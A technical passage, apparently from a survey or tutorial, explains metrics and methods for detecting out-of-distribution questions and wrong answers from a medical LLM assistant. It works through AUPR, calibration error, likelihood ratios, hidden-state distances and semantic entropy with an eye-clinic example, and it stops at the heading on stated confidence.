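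### AUPR and the dispute over rare positives

The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, or recall, and AUPR (or AUPRC) is the area under it. A common approximation is to move down the ranking, note the precision at each positive, and average these values. In the ten-answer table, the precision is 1 at A, B and C and 4/7 at G, so AUPR is about 0.89. A random ranking would score about 0.4 on average in a large test set with the same share of wrong answers. If the right answers are the positives, AUPR is about 0.92 and the random level is 0.6. Some papers therefore report two values, AUPR-out for OOD positives and AUPR-in for in-domain ones.

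The base-rate example seems to favour AUPR, since AUROC is the same in every row. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued that ROC plots can mislead readers when positives are rare. A false-alarm rate of 10% sounds small, and many readers do not work out how many false alarms it produces among thousands of negatives.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the broader claim that AUPR is generally the better metric for rare positives. Their argument starts from two formulas:

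AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPR = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of F(t) / A(t)

The averages are over the scores t of the positives. F(t) is the false-alarm rate at threshold t, and A(t) is the share of all cases that the detector flags at that threshold. In the ten-answer table, F is 0 at answers A, B and C and 0.5 at G, where the detector flags seven of the ten answers. AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875 and AUPR is 1 − 0.6 × (0.5/0.7)/4 = 0.893, the same values as before.

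A false alarm lowers AUPR more near the top of the ranking, where the detector has flagged few cases, because of the division by A(t). Swapping two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order always improves AUROC by the same amount, but it improves AUPR more if their scores are high. AUPR therefore suits a clinic whose nurse can check only the few most suspect answers, but not one that mainly needs to catch confident errors such as G, which rank low. AUPR can also favour some groups over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and repeatedly chose whichever small change to the scores improved AUPR most. These changes favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic of two versions of the simulation, AUROC fell for the 1% group.

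Van Calster and colleagues also defend AUROC because it measures only discrimination, but they add that no particular value makes a model useful. AUROC is suitable for comparing rankings, but a clinic cannot use it to estimate how many flags will be justified. Nor can it use an AUPR from a test set that is half OOD, because that base rate differs from the clinic's. The clinic needs the precision at its own threshold and with its own share of OOD questions.

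### Accuracy after withholding answers

If the system withholds flagged answers, the clinic will want to know how accurate the remaining ones are. The accuracy-rejection curve shows this as the system withholds more answers, starting with the most suspect. In the ten-answer table, accuracy rises from 60% to 86% once the system withholds A, B and C. It then falls to 75% as the system withholds D, E and F, which are right, while keeping G, which is wrong. Withholding G raises accuracy to 100%, but by then the answer rate, the share of questions that the system still answers, has fallen to 30%.

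The area under this curve, AUARC, is the average accuracy over all answer rates. Averaging the accuracies with zero through nine answers withheld gives 0.83. A random order would give 0.60, the accuracy when no answers are withheld, and a perfect order would give 0.89. The detector achieves 79% of the possible improvement over a random order.

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) used this curve on trivia questions answered by the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Accuracy rose from 62% on all the questions to about 90% on the half where the model's sampled answers agreed most. The AUARC was 0.85, against 0.61 for a random order and 0.87 for a perfect one. GPT-3.5, which knew more of the answers, reached 0.87 with a random order. AUARC therefore depends on the quality of both the detector and the model, so comparing it between models makes sense only alongside the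 random and perfect values.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The metrics so far need only an order, but the clinic wanted to read the scores as probabilities. A calibrated score of 0.3 means that about 30% of the answers with that score are wrong. Because few answers share exactly the same score, researchers sort them into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE), in the form that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made standard, uses bins of equal width. It takes the gap between the average score and the actual share in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. With five bins, the ten answers give:

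| Bin | Answers | Average score | Share wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | A, B | 0.925 | 1 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | C, D | 0.725 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | E, F | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | G, H | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 0 to 0.2 | I, J | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |

Every bin holds two answers, so ECE is the plain average of the gaps, 0.22. With two bins, split at 0.5, it would be 0.10, because overestimates and underestimates within a bin cancel out. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses the name "estimated calibration error" instead, because any such figure is an estimate from a finite sample.

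The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Answer A contributes (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025, and answer G contributes (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. The average over all ten answers is 0.16, where 0 is perfect. Giving every answer the base rate of 0.4 would yield 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is worse. But if only 10% of answers were wrong, giving every answer the base rate of 0.1 would yield 0.09, so a low Brier score can come from a low error rate alone.

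Van Calster and colleagues call the Brier score strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best score on average. It reflects both discrimination and calibration, so a poor score alone does not show which is at fault.

### Discrimination without calibration, and the reverse

Dividing the ten scores by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.875 but raises both ECE and the Brier score to about 0.39. Conversely, a detector that gives every answer a score of 0.4 has an ECE of 0, since 40% of the answers are wrong, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

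In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave ten open models 1,810 medical exam questions and scored their answers by semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among several sampled answers. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B from 2024, had the best AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. It also had the best AUROC in obstetrics and gynaecology, although it answered only about 51% of those questions correctly. Some larger models made fewer errors but were more confident in the ones they made. A clinic that chose its assistant by the detector's AUROC alone could therefore pick the one that gives the most wrong answers.

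With DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model from 2025, Testoni and Calixto also tried a score based on the length of the written reasoning and signs of hesitation in it, such as the word "wait". Its ECE was 0.014, better than semantic entropy's 0.051, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.79 compared with 0.84. Good calibration was to be expected because they had fitted the score to right and wrong answers from the same datasets.

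A developer can often repair calibration by using marked answers to fit an increasing curve that turns each raw score into a probability. The curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. G would still rank below D, E and F.

### What a fixed threshold needs

If the clinic states its threshold as a probability, the detector's scores must be calibrated, at least near that threshold. The rule "withhold any answer with a 20% or higher chance of being wrong" works as intended only if about 20% of the answers that score near 0.2 are wrong. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models that predict heart disease and stroke and have almost identical AUROCs (0.771 and 0.776). At a 20% risk threshold, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the second 206, because the second overestimated the risk. They also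 cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. If 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong, the clinic would need about 2,000 marked answers to include 200 wrong ones.

The clinic can set the threshold from past data instead of probabilities, for example at the score that 5% of past eye questions exceed. Conformal methods refine this idea. The scores then need not be calibrated, but new eye questions must produce the same distribution of scores as the old ones, or the false-alarm rate will drift away from 5%. The false-alarm rate also doesn't show how many OOD questions the detector will miss. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the ODIN detector with one threshold, set for 5% false alarms on photographs of animals and vehicles. It missed 4% of the images from one OOD collection, 11% from another, and 51% from a collection of house-number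 photographs, although the AUROC on the house numbers was still 0.90.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using one threshold for all OOD test sets and choosing it without looking at any of them. They also propose a metric, AUTC, that rewards a wide gap between in-domain and OOD scores, because the exact threshold matters less when the gap is wide. For scores between 0 and 1, AUTC equals (1 − d)/2, where d is the difference between the two groups' average scores. Van Calster and colleagues classify d as an improper metric because a detector can improve it by exaggerating its probabilities. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC may conflict with calibration, so it suits a clinic that only needs a cut-off and never presents the score as a probability. The clinic still has to set the cut-off before it knows which unusual topics, such as COVID-19 or a newly approved eye drop,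 the next questions will cover.

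## Comparing a text with reference data: likelihoods and distances

A developer who cannot predict unusual questions can still collect typical ones as a reference set and compare each new text with them. The developer can compute the text's probability under a language model or measure how far a model's hidden states for the text lie from those for the reference set. Both methods can be very good at finding text from another source, but they are much worse at finding wrong answers.

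### Why unusual text can look probable

The simplest score treats texts that are less probable under the model as more likely to be out-of-distribution. This can rank nearly every pair of texts backward. With Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.008 for distinguishing newsgroup posts from sentences in film reviews. Zhang and colleagues connect this failure with a "paradox" that other researchers found in image generators in 2018. Some generators trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers.

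Much of the problem in text comes from length. A long post is usually far less probable than a single sentence, even if its individual tokens are easier to predict. In the eye clinic, a long, ordinary account of a patient's symptoms would look more out-of-distribution than "covid treatment?".

Perplexity removes the direct effect of length by averaging over the T tokens of the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

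A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, regardless of their source. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarising model, on BBC News articles. They then tried to detect articles from other sources by the perplexity of the model's summaries. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.42, so these summaries usually had lower perplexity than those of BBC articles. On CNN articles the model often wrote "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that is presumably easy to predict.

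Perplexity also did poorly on medical questions. In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MedMCQA, which was also the reference set. The OOD questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.71 for law and 0.65 for clinical knowledge, but only 0.38 for anatomy.

### The likelihood ratio

A better score also considers how probable the text would be if it came from somewhere else. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, explains why. Let p_in(x) be the probability of text x among in-domain texts and p_out(x) its probability among OOD texts. A detector amounts to a set R of texts that it flags. Its false-alarm rate F(R) is the sum of p_in(x) over R, and its detection rate D(R) is the sum of p_out(x) over R. The lemma states that no detector with the same or a lower false-alarm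 rate can beat the set R* of texts for which

p_out(x) / p_in(x) > t

The proof is short:

1. For every text in R*, p_out(x) − t × p_in(x) is positive. For every other text, it is zero or negative.
2. Any rival set R leaves out some texts from R* or adds some from outside it. Neither change can increase the sum of p_out(x) − t × p_in(x) over the flagged texts.
3. Therefore D(R*) − t × F(R*) ≥ D(R) − t × F(R), which rearranges to D(R*) − D(R) ≥ t × (F(R*) − F(R)).
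4. If R has no more false alarms than R*, the right-hand side is at least zero, so R* detects at least as many OOD texts.

In practice nobody knows either distribution. Zhang and colleagues use a fine-tuned model for p_in and the base model from which it was made for p_out. The base model has read a huge variety of text, so it serves as a rough model of everything a person might plausibly write. The suspicion score is

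S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose the eye clinic has a base model and a version fine-tuned on its past questions. In this fictional example, "Can I stop latanoprost before my cataract surgery?" has a log-probability of −45 under the base model and −33 under the fine-tuned one, while "How do I treat COVID-19?" has −18 and −19. By raw likelihood under the fine-tuned model, the COVID-19 question looks more ordinary, since −19 is higher than −33. The logarithm of the ratio of base to fine-tuned likelihood is −12 for the latanoprost question and +1 for the COVID-19 question, which correctly ranks the COVID-19 question as less typical of the clinic.

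The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000 for the newsgroup posts and film-review sentences, and from 0.755 to 1.000 when the OOD cases were full-length film reviews. It therefore also removes the need to decide whether a high or a low raw score indicates OOD text. These are far-OOD tests, which several older methods also nearly solved. The improvement was smaller but consistent on near OOD, which Zhang and colleagues tested with short requests to digital assistants. The AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.99 on one dataset and from 0.82 to 0.92 on another, which had 150 in-domain classes. An older method reached 0.98 on the second dataset by using the class labels, which a clinic's past questions don't have.

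The lemma guarantees the best possible detector only for the true distributions, and the base model is only a stand-in. On a collection of text-message spam, the ratio did worse than raw likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.96. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words on purpose, so the messages do not resemble the natural language that the base model represents. Both models assign such text a low probability, and the ratio cancels this out. When the researchers also fine-tuned the base model on spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000. In an eye clinic, the cancellation might help when a patient misspells "pressure", but it could also hide a question too garbled for the assistant to understand.

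### Scoring the question, the answer or both

Questions to an assistant are often short, so the ratio has few tokens to work with. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model write an answer and compared four scores, each with the base model's probability on top and the fine-tuned model's below:

- The question score uses the probability of the question q.
- The answer score uses the probability of the answer a as a text on its own, without the question.
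- The joint score uses the probability of the question and answer together.
- The conditional score uses the probability of the answer given the question, which makes it the joint score divided by the question score.

Researchers expected a specialised model to give strange answers outside its field. MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, did so when they asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. It divided 30 states by 50, got 60%, multiplied that by 50 and concluded "30".

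The medical experiment used medicine-chat-7B, another specialised version of Llama 2, with in-domain questions from PubMedQA. The OOD questions came from SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on general topics) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). Each cell gives AUROC first and AUPR second.

| OOD questions | Question score | Answer score | Joint score | Conditional score |
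|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.19 |
| BoolQ | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.63 | 0.35 / 0.24 |
| PIQA | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.25 / 0.29 |

The question score has the higher AUROC in every row, but the answer score has the higher AUPR in the first two, by a wide margin against SQuAD 2.0. Explaining this difference requires knowing which cases AUPR treats as positives. The reported values make sense if the medical questions are the positives and the ranking starts with the least suspect, although Zhang and colleagues label the metric "AUPR (OOD)". PubMedQA's test set has 500 questions and the public development set of SQuAD 2.0 has nearly 12,000. If the OOD questions were the positives, they would make up about 96% of the cases, and even the worst possible ranking would have an AUPR of about 0.86. With the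 medical questions as the positives, a random ranking would score about 0.04, so the reported 0.27 and 0.65 are both far above chance.

Under this reading, AUPR depends heavily on the questions that look most ordinary. Suppose a detector ranks everything perfectly except for 2% of the SQuAD questions, about 240, which it ranks as more ordinary than any medical question. The AUROC would still be 0.98, but the AUPR would drop to about 0.46, because 240 misranked questions are many compared with 500 medical ones. The question score probably makes some errors of this kind. The answer score ranks fewer general questions as very ordinary, which also explains its better FPR95 (37% against 43%). Its AUROC is still lower, so it must do worse at thresholds that raise few false alarms, where it seems to rate a good number of medical questions as highly suspect.

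A clinic that must catch nearly every general question therefore has some reason to prefer the answer score, while a clinic that can check only a few flagged questions should prefer the question score. Either score would be awkward to use at the FPR95 threshold, where more than a third of ordinary medical questions are falsely flagged.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answer score "consistently outperforms" the others. By AUROC, their full results do not support this. They cover 18 combinations of model, in-domain data and OOD data from mathematics, law and medicine, and the answer score has the highest AUROC only in the three from law. In mathematics, the conditional or joint score usually has the highest. A better argument for the answer score is that its AUROC never falls below 0.50, while the question score falls to 0.05, the joint score to 0.20 and the conditional score to 0.005.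 That stability is useful to a developer who cannot test on the right OOD questions. But for a medical assistant like this one, the three medical results are more relevant than the average over other fields.

The conditional score probably fails in medicine because it reflects how much fine-tuning changed the model's way of answering. The fine-tuned model wrote the answer, so it will usually give that answer a higher probability than the base model does, whatever the question was. If that change is larger for general questions than for medical ones, the score ranks them in the wrong order.

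Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the ratio to decide which of two models should answer. The eye clinic could send questions with a low score to its specialised assistant and the rest to a general model, so the patient with COVID-19 would still get an answer.

### Distance between hidden states

A distance method represents each text as a point. The usual recipe averages the hidden states h_1 to h_L of its L tokens into a single vector z. From the reference set, it computes the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is then

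M(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

Strictly speaking, this is the squared distance, but the ranking is the same. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the reference texts vary little. Suppose each vector has two numbers, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.1 and 10, because the two numbers tend to rise and fall together in the reference set.

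Real hidden states are much longer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the covariance matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries. The matrix has no inverse unless the reference set contains more than 4,096 texts, so a clinic with a few hundred past questions would need to shorten the vectors or simplify the matrix.

If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, M(z) equals −2 times the logarithm of their probability density, plus a constant. The Mahalanobis distance is thus a raw likelihood again, computed from hidden states instead of words, and it ignores how common such vectors are elsewhere. Ren and colleagues applied the same remedy as in the likelihood ratio. They fitted another mean and covariance to a broad background collection of web text and subtracted the distances:

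relative distance = M_reference(z) − M_background(z)

A text that is unusual by any standard has a large value for both, and the two values largely cancel. A text that is unusual for the clinic but ordinary on the web gets a high score.

Their experiments used models that read the whole input with one network, the encoder, and write the output with another, the decoder. This let them measure separate distances for the input and the output. The table shows the AUROC with a reference set of 10,000 BBC News articles and their summaries.

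| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other newspapers | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 |
| Distance, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 |
| Distance, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 |

Subtracting the background helped most on near OOD, the news articles from other publishers. Here the outputs were more useful for detection than the inputs, possibly because a bad summary, such as one that repeats itself, differs greatly from a human-written one. In translation from English to French, the input usually worked better. The relative input distance detected medical documents with an AUROC of 0.84 but failed on legal ones (0.39). The legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set, which may be why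 every method missed them.

### Distance and the quality of an answer

Ren and colleagues proposed selective generation, in which the system predicts the quality of each output and withholds those predicted to be poor. They preferred this to withholding every OOD output because a summariser trained on BBC articles can do a decent job on CNN ones. To test the approach, they asked people to rate 400 summaries from four sources on a scale of 1 to 5. They measured how well each score agreed with these ratings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely.

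Across all four sources, the relative output distance predicted the ratings better than perplexity did (0.39 against 0.30), and adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave 0.42. Among the BBC articles alone, the distance barely predicted the ratings (0.05, compared with 0.26 for perplexity). A separate model that checked whether the summary followed from the article did best on those articles, at 0.34. The distance mostly reflected which sources tend to get poor summaries, and it could not identify the poor summaries within the familiar source. In the eye clinic example, those would be the wrong answers about eye drops.

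Later work on question answering had similar results. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 scores for detecting hallucinations, not OOD inputs, on four tasks with Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models, all small by current standards. The Mahalanobis distance and the relative distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, possibly because a hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one and need not have unusual hidden states. For example, if the assistant recommends latanoprost twice a day instead of once, the sentence looks like many other dosage instructions.

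### What averaging loses

Averaging the token vectors makes texts of different lengths comparable, but it can hide a short unusual passage. If ten tokens in a message of 200 are unusual, each shifted by 10 units in the same direction, the average moves by only 0.5 units. So if a patient writes a long message about her glaucoma drops and adds one sentence about chest pain, that sentence might go undetected.

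*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which each text has two tokens and two numbers represent each token. Every in-domain text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No token in one group resembles a token in the other, but the average of each text's tokens is close to (0, 0), so a distance between averages cannot separate the groups.

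Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which token i has a weight proportional to exp(β h_i · w). Here w is a learned vector called a query, and β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that match it. The method compares the weighted average for the new text with the corresponding average for the whole reference set, repeats this with many queries and adds up the squared differences. With β = 0, all tokens have equal weight and, given enough queries, the result is the Mahalanobis distance. In the two-token example, a slightly modified version learned a query close to one of the two in-domain positions. This separated the texts perfectly because every in-domain text has a token there and no OOD text does.

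With BBC articles as the reference set, the improvement on real text was large. Hofmann and colleagues treat in-domain texts as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the detector misses. The average FPR95 over four OOD sources fell from 40% for the Mahalanobis distance to 5%, and for CNN and Daily Mail articles it fell from 92% to 13%. Detection was harder in translation, where FPR95 fell from 80% to 75% on average and from 67% to 62% for medical documents. All figures use distances computed from the input.

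Any single AUROC calls for caution, because these results differ widely from the earlier ones. Hofmann and colleagues also fine-tuned PEGASUS on BBC articles, but they measured an AUROC of 0.63 for the plain output distance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, while Ren and colleagues had reported 0.94. For translations of texts about information technology, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.91 in the new experiments and 0.34 in the old ones. Hofmann and colleagues had trained their translation model for 100,000 steps, compared with 2 million for the older model. A score can apparently change from good to worse than chance when the same kind of model is trained differently, so a clinic would have to retest the detector after each update.

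### Features from medical fine-tuning

Measuring a distance in a different part of the network can also improve it. The parts changed by fine-tuning are a natural choice, since fine-tuning teaches the model what is particular to the reference set. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on in-domain data can improve OOD detection.

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction BAx to a layer's original output Wx, where x is the layer's input. Training changes only the narrow matrices A and B, while W stays fixed. In the experiment by Salimbeni and colleagues, A reduced the 4,096 numbers of the hidden state to 16, at two places in each of the model's 32 layers. They averaged these short vectors over the tokens and computed the Mahalanobis distance from the MedMCQA questions. The table compares this with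 the usual distance, which uses the last layer.

| OOD questions from MMLU | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LoRA features |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| College biology | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Computer science | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Law | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the last layer, the anatomy questions from MMLU were usually closer to the centre of the reference set than MedMCQA's own questions. Saghir (2026) found in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* that such backward rankings can occur even when the features contain enough information to tell the groups apart. The relative distance, with PubMedQA as the background, also largely corrected the last-layer rankings, raising the AUROC to 0.73 for anatomy and 0.69 for clinical knowledge. Unlike the relative distance, the LoRA features do well without a background collection.

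Anatomy is one of MedMCQA's own subjects, so the detector is identifying questions that come from a different examination. These questions are OOD under the definition used here, but refusing to answer them for that reason would make a medical assistant less useful. Salimbeni and colleagues also tested whether the score identifies wrong answers, which is more relevant in practice. The LoRA distance had become much better at identifying a question's source, but its AUROC for detecting errors was only 0.51 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, reached 0.54 to 0.55, and combining the two gave at most 0.59.

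With the Mahalanobis distance, the region that counts as normal is a single ellipse around the reference data. If the clinic's questions form one cluster about glaucoma and another about cataracts, the ellipse also includes the empty space between them. In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) instead divide the LoRA features into clusters, put a slightly larger box around each, and flag any question that falls outside every box. They also add a term to the fine-tuning objective that keeps a question and its paraphrase close together.

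The test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with medical examination questions as the reference set and 100 questions per OOD subject. With both methods set to accept 95% of in-domain questions, the boxes flagged 55% of anatomy questions and 91% of nutrition questions, compared with 25% and 35% for the Mahalanobis distance. The boxes also wrongly flagged only 3% of paraphrased medical questions, compared with 7%. Much of the gain seems to come from the special fine-tuning. Without it, a version of the boxes caught 22% of anatomy questions and wrongly flagged 9% of the paraphrases, while the Mahalanobis distance caught 24% and wrongly flagged 6%. Flagging nutrition questions may also sometimes be a mistake, since a patient with diabetic eye disease may have good reason to ask about nutrition.

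Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, used far fewer examples, drawing a boundary around the hidden states of 20 reference texts in two 3-billion-parameter models, and reported good results in some layers. But the test had only 20 items, none of them medical, and one of the off-topic items was a request for a margarita recipe. The test was too small and too easy to show how the method would handle a near-OOD question in a clinic.

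### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood or perplexity | Probability of each token in the scored text | Reference texts to set the threshold | None |
| Likelihood ratio | The same, from two models | Reference texts for fine-tuning and to set the threshold | The base model and its fine-tuned version |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states | Usually thousands of reference texts | None |
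| Relative distance | Hidden states | The same, plus background texts | A background that resembles the likely OOD questions |
| Attention pooling (AP-OOD) | Hidden state of every token | 100,000 reference texts in the experiments | A short training run for the detector |
| LoRA features | The output of matrix A in each layer | The fine-tuning data | A model fine-tuned with LoRA whose corrections are still separate |

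A clinic that runs EYE-LLaMA on its own machines can meet most of these requirements, although it may have to repeat the fine-tuning to obtain LoRA features. The neuron-switching method that Gupta and colleagues tested on the same model needs similar access. A clinic that rents a general-purpose model often has no such access. If the supplier returns probabilities, they may cover only the answer, so the clinic cannot compute the question score. Even when a supplier hosts a LoRA-tuned model, the model's developers often merge the small LoRA matrices into the main weights to make it faster, and Salimbeni and colleagues note that hosting platforms do not normally give access to the features.

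The secrecy and breadth of large models' training data make it hard to use as a reference. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that these models are trained in several phases, so it is unclear which phase should define "in-distribution".

A clinic that runs a small open model alongside the rented one can still score its questions. To compute the likelihood ratio, it would need two copies of the small model, one of them fine-tuned on the past questions. It could also run the rented model's answers through both copies to score them. The answer score would probably be much less useful, however, because it relies on a specialised model giving strange answers outside its field. A general model would give the patient with COVID-19 a fluent, ordinary-looking answer, whether or not the advice was right.

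## Disagreement between sampled answers, and stated confidence

If a general model writes every answer in the same fluent style, a single answer gives little sign of error, but several answers to the same question can reveal more. When the eye clinic's assistant recommends latanoprost once a day on one run and three times a day on another, at least one answer must be wrong. Scores based on such disagreement need no reference set, and some need only the generated text, so the clinic can use those with a rented model. These scores measure the model's uncertainty, not where a question came from. Every AUROC in this section measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones.

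### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of sampled answers are spread. An early version of the method dates from 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a general detector for confabulations. It has three steps:

1. The system asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling.
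2. It sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning.
3. It computes the entropy of the groups, which is low if most answers fall into one group and high if they are spread over many.

In the second step, a language model checks whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other, given the question.

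If P(C) is the share of answers in group C, the entropy is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) × ln P(C)

Suppose a patient asks how often to use latanoprost. Six of the ten answers say once a day, three say twice a day and one says three times a day. The entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If all ten answers are "once a day", they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. The maximum is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when all ten answers have different meanings.

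Grouping the answers by meaning is essential. If the model words all ten sentences differently, entropy computed from exact wording is 2.30 in both examples, even though the answers in the second example agree completely.

Counting answers, as here, requires only their text. The original version weights each answer by its probability, which requires token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. A simpler measure, sample consistency, is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. In the first example, consistency is 0.6, so the suspicion score is 0.4. If the other four answers were all "twice a day", consistency would still be 0.6, but the entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.67.

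The software can group answers incorrectly. In one example, it separated answers that gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" from one that gave only the year, so the entropy was high although the answers did not conflict. The same could happen with "once a day" and "once a day, in the evening", since the second entails the first but the first does not entail the second. In medicine, it would be worse to group answers that do conflict. For example, if the software overlooked a decimal point, it could put two very different doses in the same group.

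Long answers are harder to compare because two of them may agree on some points and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues tested a solution on 21 short biographies by GPT-4. They had a model split the biographies into 150 claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy of the answers across its six questions. This method detected the 45 false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. But it required 18 new answers per claim, so checking a chatbot's reply to a patient, which may contain a dozen claims, could require more than 200.

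### Results on biomedical questions, and the limit to confabulations

The main test of semantic entropy used single-sentence answers from six open models, including three sizes of Llama 2 Chat from 2023. The questions came from five datasets, including BioASQ. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the accompanying source texts because the models made too few errors to study when given them. They used GPT-4 to mark each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer.

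Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Entropy based on wording and a classifier trained on the models' hidden states to predict errors both averaged 0.69. BioASQ was the only biomedical dataset, so these averages mostly reflect performance on trivia, general knowledge and simple arithmetic.

Two biomedical examples show the kind of error the method is good at finding. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct mutation of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes named G12D instead. When asked what STARD10 does, a protein that transports lipids, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat described a different function almost every time, from controlling the cell's skeleton to regulating the exchange of genes between chromosomes.

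Confabulations are wrong answers that depend on chance. Farquhar and colleagues exclude from this category errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception or its reasoning fails systematically. They nevertheless counted every kind of wrong answer as a positive when computing the AUROC of 0.79, and they take the good result as evidence that confabulations made up a large share of these models' errors.

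### Token probabilities

Token-probability scores use the probabilities the model computes while writing its answer, so they need no extra runs. Common versions use the average token probability, the lowest token probability, or the negative log-probability of the whole answer.

Averaging token probabilities can hide the one token about which the model was uncertain. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a kind of drug poisoning. The model was very uncertain about the first of the name's five tokens ("Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity"), but the rest were easy to predict after "Ant". The average probability was therefore 0.754, which looks reassuring.

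If the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the other four have 0.95 each, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.08. The product reflects the doubt about the first token, but it is also low for any long answer and whenever the model could have worded the same diagnosis differently.

Even a good estimate of the next word does not estimate the patient's condition. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before any test result is known. A diagnosis can have a high next-word probability because textbooks mention it often, even when the patient is unlikely to have it.

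In multiple choice, where wording and length do not matter, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token probabilities are a promising way to predict whether an answer is right and help offset the models' overconfidence.

### Stated confidence

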